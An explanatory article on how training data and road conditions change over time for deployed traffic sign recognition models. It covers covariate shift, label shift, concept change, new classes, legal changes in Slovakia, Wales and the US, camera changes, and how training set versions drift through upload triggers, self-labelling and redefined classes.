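# Changes over time in traffic sign training data and the safety of deployed sign recognition

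## How a traffic sign model is trained, and what it means for its data to change

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the function in a vehicle that finds road signs in camera images and identifies their type. Carmakers began selling it around 2008, at first for little more than round speed limit signs. In the European Union, it now feeds intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which has been mandatory on new cars since July 2024. ISA shows the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car when the car exceeds it. Automated vehicles also need TSR to stop and give way where signs require it.

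Almost every current sign recognition system learns from examples. A developer collects images of signs, annotators label each one with its type, and a training program fits a neural network to the labelled images. The finished network then stays in cars for years, during which road authorities put up new kinds of sign, parliaments change speed limits and carmakers fit different cameras. It therefore has to classify images from a later period than those it was trained on. Whether that matters for safety depends on what has changed and where the change takes effect between the camera and the driver.

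### From camera image to speed warning

Suppose a car approaches a round 80 km/h sign while a camera behind its windscreen takes about 25 images a second. In the early images, the sign may be only 15 pixels across, which makes the digits hard to read even for a person. In the last images before the car passes, the sign may be over 200 pixels across but blurred by motion.

The first step is detection, which Hanel and Stilla define as deciding whether an image, or a patch of one, shows a traffic sign or some other object. They use "recognition" for the next step, which takes a patch that shows a sign and determines what the sign means. "Classification" is a clearer word for that step, because the "recognition" in TSR refers to the whole function.

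The classifier scales the patch to a fixed size, say 48 by 48 pixels, and computes a score for each sign type on a fixed list. The scores add up to one, and the classifier outputs the type with the highest score. For the sign in the example, the scores might be 0.7 for 80, 0.2 for 60 and 0.1 for all other types combined. A classifier with 43 types on its list must choose one of those 43, whatever is in the picture, unless the developer has added a "none of these" option.

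The camera takes many images of the same sign, so a tracker links the patches that belong to one physical sign and combines their scores. If each of five images had an independent 10% chance (again illustrative) of a wrong answer, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But errors on real images of one sign are not independent. Dirt on the sign or a low sun behind it spoils all of them, and then voting helps little.

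Next the car combines the camera's reading with map data. The map can supply a limit when no sign is in view, as well as context that the picture lacks. For example, a 60 sign means miles per hour in Northern Ireland but kilometres per hour just across the border in the Republic. If the camera and map data conflict, the car chooses between them using a rule written by the developer. The result goes to the dashboard as a speed limit, to the ISA warning, or, in a vehicle with more automation, to the software that controls speed.

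Each step can lose signs or add errors. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2010 system for 48 sign types that reached 85.3% for detection and classification together, although its classification errors stayed below 9%. That system is old, but it is still true that the classifier's accuracy alone does not show how accurate the driver's warnings will be.

### How a training set comes about

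The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a widely used public set of sign images. Stallkamp and colleagues, who made it, describe the many decisions involved. They drove on different types of road in Germany in March, October and November 2010, only in daylight, and recorded about ten hours of video with one model of camera. Annotators then marked the signs in the video and labelled each with its class, or type. This produced 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. A "track" is the sequence of images of one physical sign as the car passes it.

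The team then discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images, followed by the 27 classes left with fewer than nine tracks. From each remaining track, they kept 30 images at equal intervals. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes, which at 30 images per track makes 1,728 physical signs.

The rule of 30 images per sign changes the proportions of the set. A car that passes a sign slowly records more images of it. If a sign is in view over 60 metres, a camera at 25 images a second takes 180 pictures of it at 30 km/h and 45 at 120 km/h (illustrative numbers; the raw GTSRB tracks ran from about 5 to 250 images). The rule gives every physical sign equal weight, so stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits don't take up a larger share just because cars pass them slowly. Either way of counting is defensible, but a later collection that keeps every image will have different proportions from GTSRB even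 if the signs in Germany haven't changed.

Published dates and image counts for the dataset also vary. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011), the earlier paper on the same data, puts the raw material at about 133,000 images, with the same number of signs and classes. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GTSRB under the year 2013 with 51,839 images. The one-image difference is harmless, but a reader who took 2013 as the year the pictures were taken would date them three years too late.

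The problem is worse in Zhao and colleagues' own dataset, TS-1M, which merges public datasets and internet images into 454 harmonised categories. It contains 1,267,558 images, including artificially altered copies. Its source datasets were published between 2011 and 2025, so it has no single recording date. To reason about change over time, a developer needs a *training set version*, which is a dated, frozen copy of the labelled images used to train one release of the model.

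Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the correct label usually gets the highest score. A team from the Swiss institute IDSIA won the GTSRB competition with networks that each went through the training images about 25 times, with the images randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled on every pass. Such alterations widen the range of pictures a network can handle, for example by turning a straight 80 sign into a tilted one, but they cannot add a sign type that is missing from the original photographs.

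Stallkamp and colleagues set a quarter of the images aside as a test set. They kept all 30 images of each physical sign on the same side of the split so that near-identical pictures would not appear in both training and test. IDSIA's committee of networks, which pooled their outputs, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. Human testers averaged 98.84%, and the best scored 99.22%. The best entry on the public leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, stands at 99.71%.

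Such figures are of very little use in predicting how well a car will recognise signs some years later. The test signs came from the same drives, the same camera and the same 43 classes as the training signs, and the split preserved the class proportions by design. The test therefore measures how well a network recognises signs it has not seen before, from the same period as its training data. One result hints at what happens at the edge of that data. A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. The committee misclassified half of that sign's images, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly gone. People generally have no trouble with this sign, because nothing else on the road has its shape.

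### Why the model stays fixed after release

Once a network has passed its tests, the developer freezes its weights, so the car runs the tested version until the developer ships another release. If the network kept learning as the car drove, two cars that left the factory with the same software would soon behave differently, and the test results would no longer apply to either.

A more basic obstacle is that the car has nothing reliable to learn from. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) uses the term "natural labels" for cases where a system can check its own predictions. For example, an estimated arrival time can be compared with the true one when the journey ends. When a car misreads a speed limit, no later event reliably reveals the error. The driver may ignore the warning, but drivers ignore correct warnings too. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine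 Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that a trained model runs on data whose true labels are unknown, so nobody can compute its accuracy directly.

A frozen model can thus become less accurate over time. If 2% of its answers were wrong in the year of release and 4% are wrong five years later (illustrative numbers), the images, the signs or the rules have changed.

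### An instruction to test for change

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) suggests, among other actions, that developers test the TSR model to validate "how the training data changes over time". The suggestion appears under MEASURE 2.3, an entry about measuring performance before deployment. The profile applies the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to sign recognition in vehicles at automation level 3 and above, where the vehicle drives itself under at least some conditions. ISA falls outside that scope, though its training data ages in the same way.

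This instruction has only modest authority, because the profile that contains it is neither a standard nor official NIST guidance. The profile is version 0.0, dated December 2023, and a reference to the "appendix of this thesis" shows that it came from a thesis. NIST hosts it on its website but states on its *Use Cases* page that the institute does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach to using the framework. The profile includes a scheme for scoring risks, but for this test it does not specify a statistic, a sample size, an interval, or how much change should cause concern.

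NIST's companion text to the framework, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2.4*, is a little more concrete. It describes drift as a changing environment that leaves a system outside the assumptions of its design, and it suggests hypothesis testing or human expertise to measure differences in the distribution of new inputs or outputs, but it doesn't specify which method to use. The gap extends beyond traffic signs. NIST (2026), in its report AI 800-4 on monitoring AI systems after deployment, still calls best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology in this area nascent.

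Carlton and Eshete's instruction is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it is odd, because the training set of a given release is a fixed copy, and running the model would not reveal a change in it anyway. The instruction could sensibly mean three things, which call for different data.

The developer has every version of the training set, with labels, and can compare one version with the next before anything goes into a car. The comparison shows what the developer changed, on purpose or by accident, such as added classes, redefined labels or a new source of images. It shows changes on the road only to the extent that someone has collected data on them.

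The training set can be compared with a *field sample*, meaning images or model outputs collected from vehicles in use during a stated period. This comparison comes closest to the safety question because it sets what the model learned from beside what it now has to handle. Carlton and Eshete lean toward this comparison elsewhere in the profile, where they pass on advice to track data during training, testing and use. But the two bodies of data differ from the first day. A set like GTSRB contains no night images, no rare classes and exactly 30 pictures per sign, while a field sample contains whatever the cars passed, usually without labels. Statisticians call any difference between the distributions of two bodies of data a *shift*, so a shift between the training set and the field sample need not have anything to do with time.

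When one field sample is compared with a later one, both can be selected the same way, so a difference is more likely to be *drift*, a shift over time in the data a deployed model receives. But the difference may also arise because the fleet has grown or moved to other roads, or because the samples come from different seasons. The comparison also won't reveal a problem with a type of sign that the model fails on equally often in both samples.

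In each case, one side is the *reference set*, the fixed data that the developer compares later data against. A report that a sign recogniser's data "has drifted" means little unless it specifies the reference set.

### Four kinds of shift

If x is an image and y is its correct label, P(x) is the distribution of images, or how often each kind of image occurs. P(y) is the distribution of labels, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given an image. Ackerman and colleagues note that the literature uses the names for changes in these distributions inconsistently, so the definitions matter more than the names.

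**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same, meaning that the images look different but any given image still has the same correct label. For example, if a carmaker fits a new camera with a different exposure control, an 80 sign comes out paler than in the training images but is still an 80 sign. The overexposed diamond in GTSRB shows how such a change can cause errors even when the network has learned the sign type well.

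**Label shift** is a change in P(y), the share of each sign type, while P(x|y), the appearance of each type, stays the same. It happens, for example, when a city replaces half of its speed limit 50 signs with speed limit 30 signs. The overall error rate can then change, because a classifier is more accurate on some types than on others. In the GTSRB competition, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) classified 95.95% of speed limit signs correctly but only 87.50% of derestriction signs, which mark the end of a restriction. With these measured accuracies, the classifier would err on about 4.5% of images from a hypothetical road network with 5% derestriction signs and 95% speed limit signs. If the share of derestriction signs rose to 20%, it would err on about 5.7%.

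Label shift also affects how a classifier should interpret unclear images. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) × P(y). Suppose a blurred sign fits 30 and 80 equally well. If 80 signs are three times as common as 30 signs, the probability that it is an 80 is 75%. If the proportions reverse, the probability for the same image falls to 25%. A frozen network's weights still reflect the old proportions, so it continues to favour 80. For a sharp image this makes no difference, because only one label fits it. Ackerman and colleagues rely on this when they change the mix of handwritten digits in their experiments and treat P(y|x) as unchanged.

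**Concept change** is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same image now has a different correct answer. Suppose a parliament lowers the default limit in towns from 50 to 30 km/h. The sign at the edge of town still shows only the town's name, but the limit it implies is now 30. This is concept change for the model if y is the speed limit, because the mapping the network learned is now wrong. If y is "start of built-up area", the classifier is still right, and the error is in the table that later converts sign types into speeds. Comparing images alone cannot detect concept change, because P(x) can stay the same.

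**A new class** is a sign type for which the model has no label. In symbols, some label c has P(y = c) = 0 in the training set and P(y = c) > 0 on the road. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of rabbit pictures that reach a classifier for cats and dogs. In their experiments, they trained a model on nine of the ten digits and then showed it the tenth, which it could only classify as one of the other nine. Similarly, when a car meets a sign for a new kind of traffic zone, its classifier may well report a familiar sign of similar shape and colour. Signs already in use can also be new classes for a model. A network trained only on GTSRB has no label for any of the 27 classes that the selection rules removed, although the benchmark's camera filmed those signs beside German roads in 2010.

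## How signs, road rules and cameras change after the training data is collected

The causes of shift differ in how fast they act and whether anyone knows when they happen. A government can change a speed limit overnight, but it publishes the date in advance. The red on a sign fades over many years, and nobody records when it becomes too pale for a camera. A new camera changes the images even though the road stays the same, and the carmaker knows the date it was fitted.

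### New and redesigned signs

Legislation introduces new sign types, sometimes at short notice. Slovakia's interior ministry introduced signs for the start and end of a cycle road in *Vyhláška Ministerstva vnútra Slovenskej republiky z 22. marca 2022* (2022). The official gazette published the decree on 25 March, and it took effect on 30 March. This gave developers five days to prepare for two new classes, although road crews need much longer to put up enough signs for many cars to meet one. Until a deployed model is updated, it is likely to misread both as signs it was trained on.

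In 2024, Czechia similarly added five new signs and altered several existing ones, according to Expats.cz's *Czechia to get new road traffic signs for 2024* (2023).

When an existing sign is redesigned, the model already has the right label, unlike with a new sign, but it has never seen the new picture. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* gives an example from Hana Stolařová, who heads the development of sign reading at the supplier Valeo. Sweden slightly changed the running figures on its sign warning of children, which a human driver would hardly notice, and the camera system mistook the new sign for a roadworks sign. This covariate shift caused two errors, since the driver got a false warning of roadworks and no warning of children. Valeo had to load the new design into its database.

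Old and new designs usually share the road for years. Slovakia redesigned many of its signs from 1 April 2020, changing shapes, symbols and some meanings, as the city of Košice explained to its residents. More than five years later, *Predbežná informácia*, an interior ministry notice of planned legislation, still listed as one aim bringing signs that predate the redesign into line with the road sign decree. A developer who replaced all the old pictures in the training set with new ones in 2020 would have made the model worse at recognizing the old signs still on the road.

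New sign designs also spread unevenly across the United States. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) is the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published the 11th edition on 19 December 2023, the first federal update since 2009, according to *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD)*, a page from Washington State's transport department (WSDOT). It took effect on 18 January 2024. States then had until 18 January 2026 to adopt it or to bring their own manual or supplement into substantial conformance with it, according to FHWA's *MUTCDs & Traffic Control Devices Information by State*.

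As of 4 June 2026, 21 states intended to use the national manual alone, 19 to add a supplement and 10 to have their own manual, according to the consultancy Kittelson (2026). Some were still finalising their texts. Images of American signs therefore need to be labelled with a state as well as a date. Even after a state adopts the manual, the new signs may not be on its roads yet. The road safety equipment trade association ATSSA reports in *NCUTCD Midyear Meeting provides update on MUTCD adoption* that the layouts of the new signs were to come out in phases after the manual.

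An official revision can also leave the signs unchanged. On 5 March 2026, FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) put Revision 1 of the 11th edition into force. The revision contains technical and editorial corrections that FHWA expected to have no substantive impact. US law now requires an update every four years, so there will be about three during the life of a car that stays in use for 12 years. Someone has to read each update to find out whether it affects the model.

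A speed limit can be a new class too. Colleagues of Auto.cz's reporters drove a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 on the Czech D3 motorway, where the limit is 150 km/h, and neither car displayed it. Auto.cz attributes this to outdated data, because the highest legal speed in the country was 130 km/h a few years earlier and the systems could not display a higher number. A cap at 130 would have suppressed the false readings of 140 and even 200 km/h that Auto.cz has also seen in Czechia, but such a cap has to change when the legal maximum does.

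### When a default limit changes

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads, which are broadly those with street lighting, from 30 to 20 mph. This changed both the signs and the limit that applies on restricted roads without speed limit signs.

Lowering the default limit from 30 to 20 mph could mean that a camera meets more 30 signs on some routes, even though fewer streets have that limit. British practice is to repeat a limit sign along a street only where the limit differs from the default. Before the change, 20 mph streets needed small repeater signs and ordinary 30 mph streets had none. Afterwards, the 20 repeaters became unnecessary, while streets that stayed at 30 needed repeaters. A developer who knew only that the default had dropped might therefore misjudge the direction of this label shift. The shift also takes place over months, as crews work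 through the streets.

The default speed limit on lit streets without signs changed overnight from 30 mph to 20 mph. A car that detects no sign on such a street has to take the limit from its map or a built-in default. If those still hold the old rule, the car displays 30 where the limit is 20, a dangerous error because the displayed limit is too high. Auto.cz reports that car maps, with few exceptions, do not update online and so go out of date. On a street without signs, the camera cannot correct them. Across the border in England, where the default is still 30 mph, a street can look the same and have a different limit.

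### The same sign under a new rule

Countries differ on whether a speed limit ends at a junction or continues until a sign ends it. Under Czech decree 294/2015 (text published by Grada, 2015), a prohibition or restriction ends at the nearest junction or at a sign that ends it. CNN Prima News warns Czech drivers that a junction does not end a speed limit in Germany. Slovakia is moving from the Czech rule to the German one. Auto.cz gives the date as 1 April 2029, and Milan Pilip, the head of the Slovak traffic police, also gives 2029 in Teraz.sk's *Pilip* (2026).

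The legislation supports the rule, but the date is less certain. The annexes to the Slovak sign decree, published as *Príloha č. 1 k vyhláške č. 30/2020 Z. z* (Zbierka zákonov Slovenskej republiky, 2020), state that no-stopping and no-parking signs lose their effect at the next junction. The entry for the speed limit sign has no such clause and provides only that a new speed limit sign ends the previous one. The junction rule for speed limits remains as a transitional provision. In the decree of March 2022, the ministry let that provision run until 31 March 2024 and moved other transitional dates from 2022 to 2024. A further five years would end on 31 March 2029, which fits the reported date, and *Predbežná informácia* refers to a five-year transition period. But the same notice announces a plan to shorten that period, so the change could come before 2029. Public consultation on the plan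 is expected in September 2026.

Suppose a country road has a general limit of 90 km/h, and a 50 km/h sign stands before a junction. The limit beyond the junction is 90 under the transitional rule but 50 under the new one. A car that cancels limits at junctions is correct until the new rule takes effect, and then it shows 90 where the limit is 50. A car that carries limits past junctions gives false warnings today but will become correct without an update when the rule changes. Cars of this second type are common. Auto.cz reports that developers could take junctions from the map data but that carmakers don't ask for this function, so Czech and Polish drivers get warnings about limits that have already ended. Adaptive cruise control that uses the displayed limit makes the same mistake.

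Slovakia also changed the meaning of some existing signs on 1 September 2026. Teraz.sk's *Novela zákona o cestnej premávke prichádza s viacerými zmenami* reports that the speed limit for vehicles that signs allow into pedestrian zones fell to 10 km/h. It also reports that U-turns at junctions with traffic lights, previously illegal unless a special sign allowed them, are now legal unless a standard no-U-turn sign forbids them. An automated vehicle that finds no U-turn sign at such a junction may therefore now make a turn that used to be illegal.

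The same amendment reportedly changed what counts as a junction. 24tv.ua's *Штрафов за парковку станет меньше*, citing the Slovak portal azet.sk, reports that exits from car parks and petrol stations no longer qualify, so a speed limit continues past them. This second-hand account needs checking against the act. If it is correct, the amendment moved the end point of some speed limits without changing the signs, the roads or the rule that a limit ends at a junction.

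### Why image comparisons miss a change in law

If images are labelled with the rule that applies, all these legal changes are concept change, meaning that the correct label for the same image changes. Developers therefore cannot detect them by comparing images, no matter how many they collect.

A two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, cannot detect a change in the law that leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Suppose a developer compares 10,000 images from the last month of the Slovak junction rule with 10,000 from the first month of the rule that replaced it, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If only the law has changed, both samples come from the same distribution, so the probability of an alarm is 5%, the same as if the law had not changed. It would still be 5% with a million images.

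The model's outputs don't reveal a change in the law, since a frozen network gives the same output for the same image. Newly labelled images may not reveal it either. If annotators record "speed limit 50", their labels will be the same before and after the change. To capture it, they would have to record the limit in force at each point of the road under the law at the time.

A change in law can indirectly change how often some signs appear, but the signs may change before or after the law takes effect. Under the new rule, a Slovak road authority that relied on junctions to end its speed limits will need more end-of-limit signs, and some of the signs now repeated after junctions will become redundant. A sensible authority will put up the end signs before the deadline and remove the redundant ones when crews are available. A developer tracking sign frequencies would see a gradual label shift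 around that date and could not infer the new rule from it.

Someone therefore has to keep track of changes to the road rules. Carlton and Eshete suggest, among other actions, naming a directly responsible individual who communicates changes to regulations. Their entry is about the legal requirements on the vehicle and its maker, but the same role makes sense for road traffic law in every country where the cars drive. That person would need to record when each rule takes effect, when any transition ends, and whether the classifier, the map or the table that converts signs into limits has to change. An official list can't replace this work. The European Commission's *Katalóg dopravných značiek* (2021) gives the speed a system should display for each national sign, but it cannot include changes made after it was published.

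The Slovak case also shows why developers shouldn't hard-code the date of a rule change. If the ministry shortens the transition, a car programmed in 2026 to switch rules on 1 April 2029 will switch too late and follow outdated rules in the meantime.

### Fading signs and electronic signs

Sunlight fades signs over years, and red pigment usually fades before black. An old speed limit sign can therefore have clear digits inside a pale pink ring. This is a form of covariate shift, and it threatens detection more than classification because the ring helps the system find the sign. If the system misses the sign, the display keeps showing the previous limit.

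Signs also lose reflectivity as weather and dirt degrade the tiny glass beads or prisms in their surface that send headlight beams back towards the car. A sign can look fine at noon but nearly black at night, so daytime images such as those in GTSRB can't show this fault.

Fading does not always cause errors. On a daytime test drive in Prague with a reporter from Auto.cz, Valeo's system correctly read a slightly bent 20 sign whose red rim had bleached considerably. This was one sign on one drive, so it shows only that a current system can read a moderately faded sign.

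The mix of fresh and faded signs on the road can stay the same even though each sign ages. If, for example, signs last 15 years and an authority replaces one fifteenth of them every year, their average age stays at about seven and a half years, and a camera records the same mix in 2026 as in 2036. The mix changes when the authority cuts its maintenance budget, or when it puts up many new signs at once, as Welsh councils did around September 2023, and they then age together. A training set collected soon after that date would contain the new Welsh signs only in good condition.

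Electronic signs show lit digits on a dark board, whereas printed signs have black digits on white. Operators can change the speed limit within minutes, so a car can't rely on a stored map for the current limit. Authorities install these signs over years, so their share of all signs grows slowly. How clearly a camera captures the digits also depends on when it takes the image, because many of the signs use light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that switch on and off too fast for the human eye to notice.

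Take a board whose LEDs run at 100 cycles a second and are lit for 2.5 of every 10 milliseconds. In bright sunlight, a camera might expose each image for one millisecond. The exposure falls entirely into the dark part of the cycle if it starts within a window of 6.5 milliseconds, so 65% of images taken at random moments would show a blank board. But a camera doesn't take pictures at random moments. At exactly 25 images a second, there are exactly four LED cycles between one image and the next, and every image catches the same part of the cycle. The board is then lit in all of them or blank in all of them. If the LEDs run at 100.1 cycles a second instead, the pattern takes ten seconds to repeat, which is longer than most signs stay in view. Voting across images therefore gives little protection. (All these figures are illustrative.)

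Many cameras also expose an image row by row, so flicker can erase a horizontal band from the digits, and the classifier may misread what remains. If the board is blank in every image, the car keeps the old limit, for example 120 km/h where the board shows 80. An exposure longer than the dark phase prevents blank boards but increases motion blur.

### New cameras and old windscreens

A developer may change the camera several times during the life of a model, for example because a supplier discontinues a sensor. The lens alone can make a difference. The width of a sign in pixels is roughly f × w / d, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels, w the width of the sign and d its distance. With f = 1,250, a sign 0.6 metres wide covers 15 pixels at 50 metres. With a wider-angle lens and f = 1,000, it reaches 15 pixels only at 40 metres. At 100 km/h, the car covers those ten metres in 0.36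 seconds, so a camera with 25 images a second gets nine fewer images at that size or larger. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

Sensors also differ in how they record colour, and some driver-assistance cameras distinguish red from other light without recording full colour. The image processor then adjusts brightness, contrast and sharpness before the network receives the image. A software update to that processor can change the images across a whole fleet within days, even though the lenses and sensors stay the same. All these changes to the images are forms of covariate shift. The new images may well look better to people and still lead to more errors, because the network was trained on the old ones.

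In fleet data, a sudden change of camera can look like a slow drift. If a tenth of the cars have the new camera after one year and half have it after five, the average image changes gradually, even though no single car's images have changed. A developer can tell the two apart by splitting the field sample by camera and software version, which are listed in the production records.

The windscreen also affects the image. Over the years, stone chips, worn wipers and a film of dirt make it scatter more light, which does most harm when the camera faces a low sun or oncoming headlights. Replacing the windscreen can change the image immediately, because the new glass may bend light differently and the camera may sit at a slightly different angle. An error of one degree shifts the apparent position of a sign 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres. On a motorway, this could be enough for the system to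 apply an exit lane's speed limit to the main carriageway, so the camera needs recalibrating after the glass is replaced.

Fleet averages are nearly useless for finding such faults. As an illustration, if 2% of readings are wrong in normal cars and 4% are wrong in the one in a hundred cars with a badly fitted windscreen, the fleet's error rate rises from 2% to only 2.02%. Drivers of the affected cars get twice as many wrong speed limits, and the only practical way to find those cars is to monitor each car individually.

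### Cars sold in new countries

When a carmaker enters a new market, the images its cars' cameras record change from the first day of sales, even though the signs there may have stood for decades. International agreements only partly standardise European signs. Auto.cz notes that red borders vary in thickness and that prohibition signs have yellow backgrounds in Sweden but white ones in the Czech Republic. The Austrian sign banning motor vehicles shows what looks like a vintage car. Czech drivers understand the sign, but a computer may not recognise it.

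Town signs matter mainly because they often mark where the general urban speed limit begins. In Sweden, they are blue with white letters, a style that Czechia uses for the borders of regions and districts. A model trained on Czech roads could therefore mistake a Swedish town sign for an administrative boundary and keep displaying the higher rural limit. A sign's position can also cause errors. In Germany, the sign for the end of a town often stands on the left, but Valeo's system concentrates on signs on the right to avoid reading advertisements or signs that vandals have turned round. The car may then miss the sign and keep the urban limit after leaving the town.

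Entering a new market can combine all four kinds of shift. Sign borders and backgrounds differ, some signs are more common, others are new to the model, and a different rule may apply to a familiar sign, as when a car designed around the Czech junction rule is driven into Germany. Because the developer chooses when to enter the market, it knows about the change without a drift alarm and can collect images and check the rules before the first sale.

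### Season and weather

Snow covers signs in winter and leaves hide them in summer. Fog lowers contrast, and long nights mean more pictures are taken by headlight. These seasonal changes can alter images more than a new camera does, but they return every year, so the training set for a car that drives all year should already include them. If it doesn't, the model had this gap when it went on sale, and calling its winter errors drift would hide their cause.

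*Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues, 2024) is better evidence for what a training set should contain from the start than for how roads change over the years, because the night, rain and fog it tested were on the roads before either of its models was trained. The paper compares a sign detector trained on 1,613 images made in a driving simulator under normal conditions with another trained on 4,296 images that also included poor light, rain, fog and rotated signs. On 32 difficult test images, four for each of eight signs, the first detector reached a precision (the share of reported signs that are correct) of 58.27% and the second 97.5%. The second detector also had more than twice as many training images, so the added conditions may not account for the whole gain.

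The choice of reference set determines whether seasonal changes trigger alarms. Suppose, for example, that 20% of a fleet's images come from after dark in June and 45% in December. Every December will show a large shift from June but may show almost none from the previous December, so a real change, such as a new camera, will stand out more clearly in the year-on-year comparison. Waiting a year for each comparison is slow, but a developer who has recorded the light and weather for each image can compare night with night and rain with rain in any month.

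Recurring conditions can also delay the errors caused by a lasting change. If a sign design introduced in April appears in the training set only in summer pictures, the model may recognize it well until snow and long nights arrive about eight months later.

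## How the training set changes from one version to the next

A developer who releases a new sign recogniser every year usually trains each one on a different set of images. New signs and new cameras account for part of the difference between two versions of the training set. Much of the rest comes from the developer's decisions about which images to collect, how to label them and which to delete. Someone who compares two versions without knowing about these decisions can easily mistake their effects for changes on the road.

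### What goes in and what comes out

At 25 images a second, a car's camera takes 90,000 images an hour, far too many to send to the developer. The developer programs the car with upload triggers, which are conditions for saving an image and sending it. A car might upload an image when the classifier's highest score is below 0.6, when the camera's reading differs from the map, or when the sign belongs to a type the developer wants more of. Each trigger selects some kinds of image over others. A low-score trigger collects blurred, dirty and unfamiliar signs, but it never collects a sign that the classifier misreads with a high score. A map-mismatch trigger can catch such a sign, but it also collects many signs that the camera read correctly and the map had recorded incorrectly.

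Buying images is quicker than collecting them when a developer needs signs from a country where it has no cars yet. But purchased images come from other cameras, the seller's annotators may have followed different rules, and the recording date may be missing. If the developer enters the purchase date instead, the images will appear more recent than they are.

A developer can also make synthetic images, for example by pasting the official drawing of a sign into street scenes. This works before any real sign is installed, which would have helped with the Slovak cycle road signs that became law five days after publication. A simpler method is to alter existing photographs. Zhao and colleagues enlarged TS-1M by about 30% this way, so only about 975,000 of its 1.27 million images are originals. They rotated, flipped, scaled or moved the sign in 40% of the copies, changed brightness, contrast or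 colour in another 40%, and added blur or noise to the rest. They limited which changes could be made to each class, since a mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign. The copies add no evidence about how common a sign is, so a comparison of versions should count only originals.

Deletions change the proportions as well. Removing duplicates, like GTSRB's limit of 30 images per sign, mainly cuts images of signs that cars pass slowly, such as stop signs. Developers also delete images for privacy, because street scenes show faces and number plates. Carlton and Eshete rate accidental capture of the surroundings as a likely risk with minor impact. Deleting every image that shows a face removes more images of city streets than of country roads. Deleting everything older than four years removes old sign designs that are still in use. Carlton and Eshete advise developers to document which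 data they excluded and why. Without such a record, nobody can later tell whether a difference between versions came from deletions or from changes on the road.

### When a deliberate change looks like drift

Suppose version 1 of a training set has 80,000 images, of which 2%, or 1,600, show electronic signs. Electronic signs also make up 2% of the signs on the road. The model reads them poorly, so the developer programs a trigger for them, and the fleet uploads 20,000 new images, of which 30%, or 6,000, are electronic. Version 2 then has 100,000 images, including 7,600 of electronic signs. Their share has risen from 2% to 7.6%, while on the road it is still 2%. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.)

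The developer's decision was sensible because the model needed more examples of a sign it read badly. But anyone who treats the two versions as a record of the roads will wrongly conclude that authorities have almost quadrupled the share of electronic signs. If version 2 becomes the reference set, the next field sample, in which 2% of signs are electronic, will make it look as if most electronic signs have disappeared.

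Measured accuracy also falls if the developer draws the test images from each version. A model that correctly classifies 99% of printed signs and 90% of electronic signs would score 98.8% on the mix of signs in version 1 but 98.3% on the mix in version 2.

The developer can correct the distortion if it knows how much the trigger overrepresented electronic signs. There are 2 electronic signs for every 98 others on the road, and 30 for every 70 among the uploads. Dividing 30/70 by 2/98 gives 21, so the fleet was 21 times as likely to upload an electronic sign as any other. If each electronic upload is weighted as 1/21 of an image, the 6,000 electronic uploads count as about 286 images, which is 2% of the reweighted total. The developer doesn't know the true share on the road in advance, but it can estimate it by having every car also upload a small random sample, say one sign in 10,000, regardless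 of the triggers.

### When the model labels its own training images

Labelling by hand is slow, so a developer may let the current model label new uploads and ask annotators to check only the labels with low confidence scores. Every sign that the model misreads with a high score then enters the next training set with the wrong label.

Suppose the fleet uploads 1,000 images of electronic speed limit signs showing 80, in which flicker has erased part of the digits. The model labels 700 of them as 80 and 100 as 60, all with high scores. It gives low scores to the other 200, and annotators label these correctly. The next training set then contains 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones. Because the wrong labels all mark the same kind of image as 60, they do more harm than 100 random annotator slips scattered over many sign types. The next model is likely to label such images as 60 with even higher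 scores, so fewer of them will reach an annotator.

The loop can also hide new classes. If the model gives a cycle road sign a familiar label with a high score, no annotator looks at the image, and the class counts don't show that a new sign exists. If the developer also uses the model to label the test images, every confident misreading counts as a correct answer.

To break the loop, annotators need to label a random sample of all uploads without seeing the model's answer. If 1% of the automatic labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 automatic labels has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. The developer should also record whether a person or a model assigned each label, so it can recheck the automatic ones later.

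### Redefined classes

The list of classes also changes from version to version. A developer might split "speed limit 60" into separate classes for printed and electronic signs, or merge two warning signs that call for the same response.

Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *CLEO*, study how a network can learn a class list that evolves in this way. Their real-world case is Mapillary Vistas, a public set of street images whose list grew from 66 to 124 classes. No official mapping connects the two lists, so the team built one by comparing the two versions' labels for the same images. Fourteen classes were entirely new and covered content previously counted as "unlabelled". The other new classes came from splitting existing ones. New classes completely replaced "billboard" and "traffic light", while the classes for the front and back of traffic signs stayed on the list but lost some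 of their content to new classes.

A change in a class's meaning is easy to overlook when its name stays the same. Both versions of Mapillary Vistas label the same photographs, so if the number of traffic sign fronts falls from the first version to the second, the cause must be a change in labeling rather than a change on the roads.

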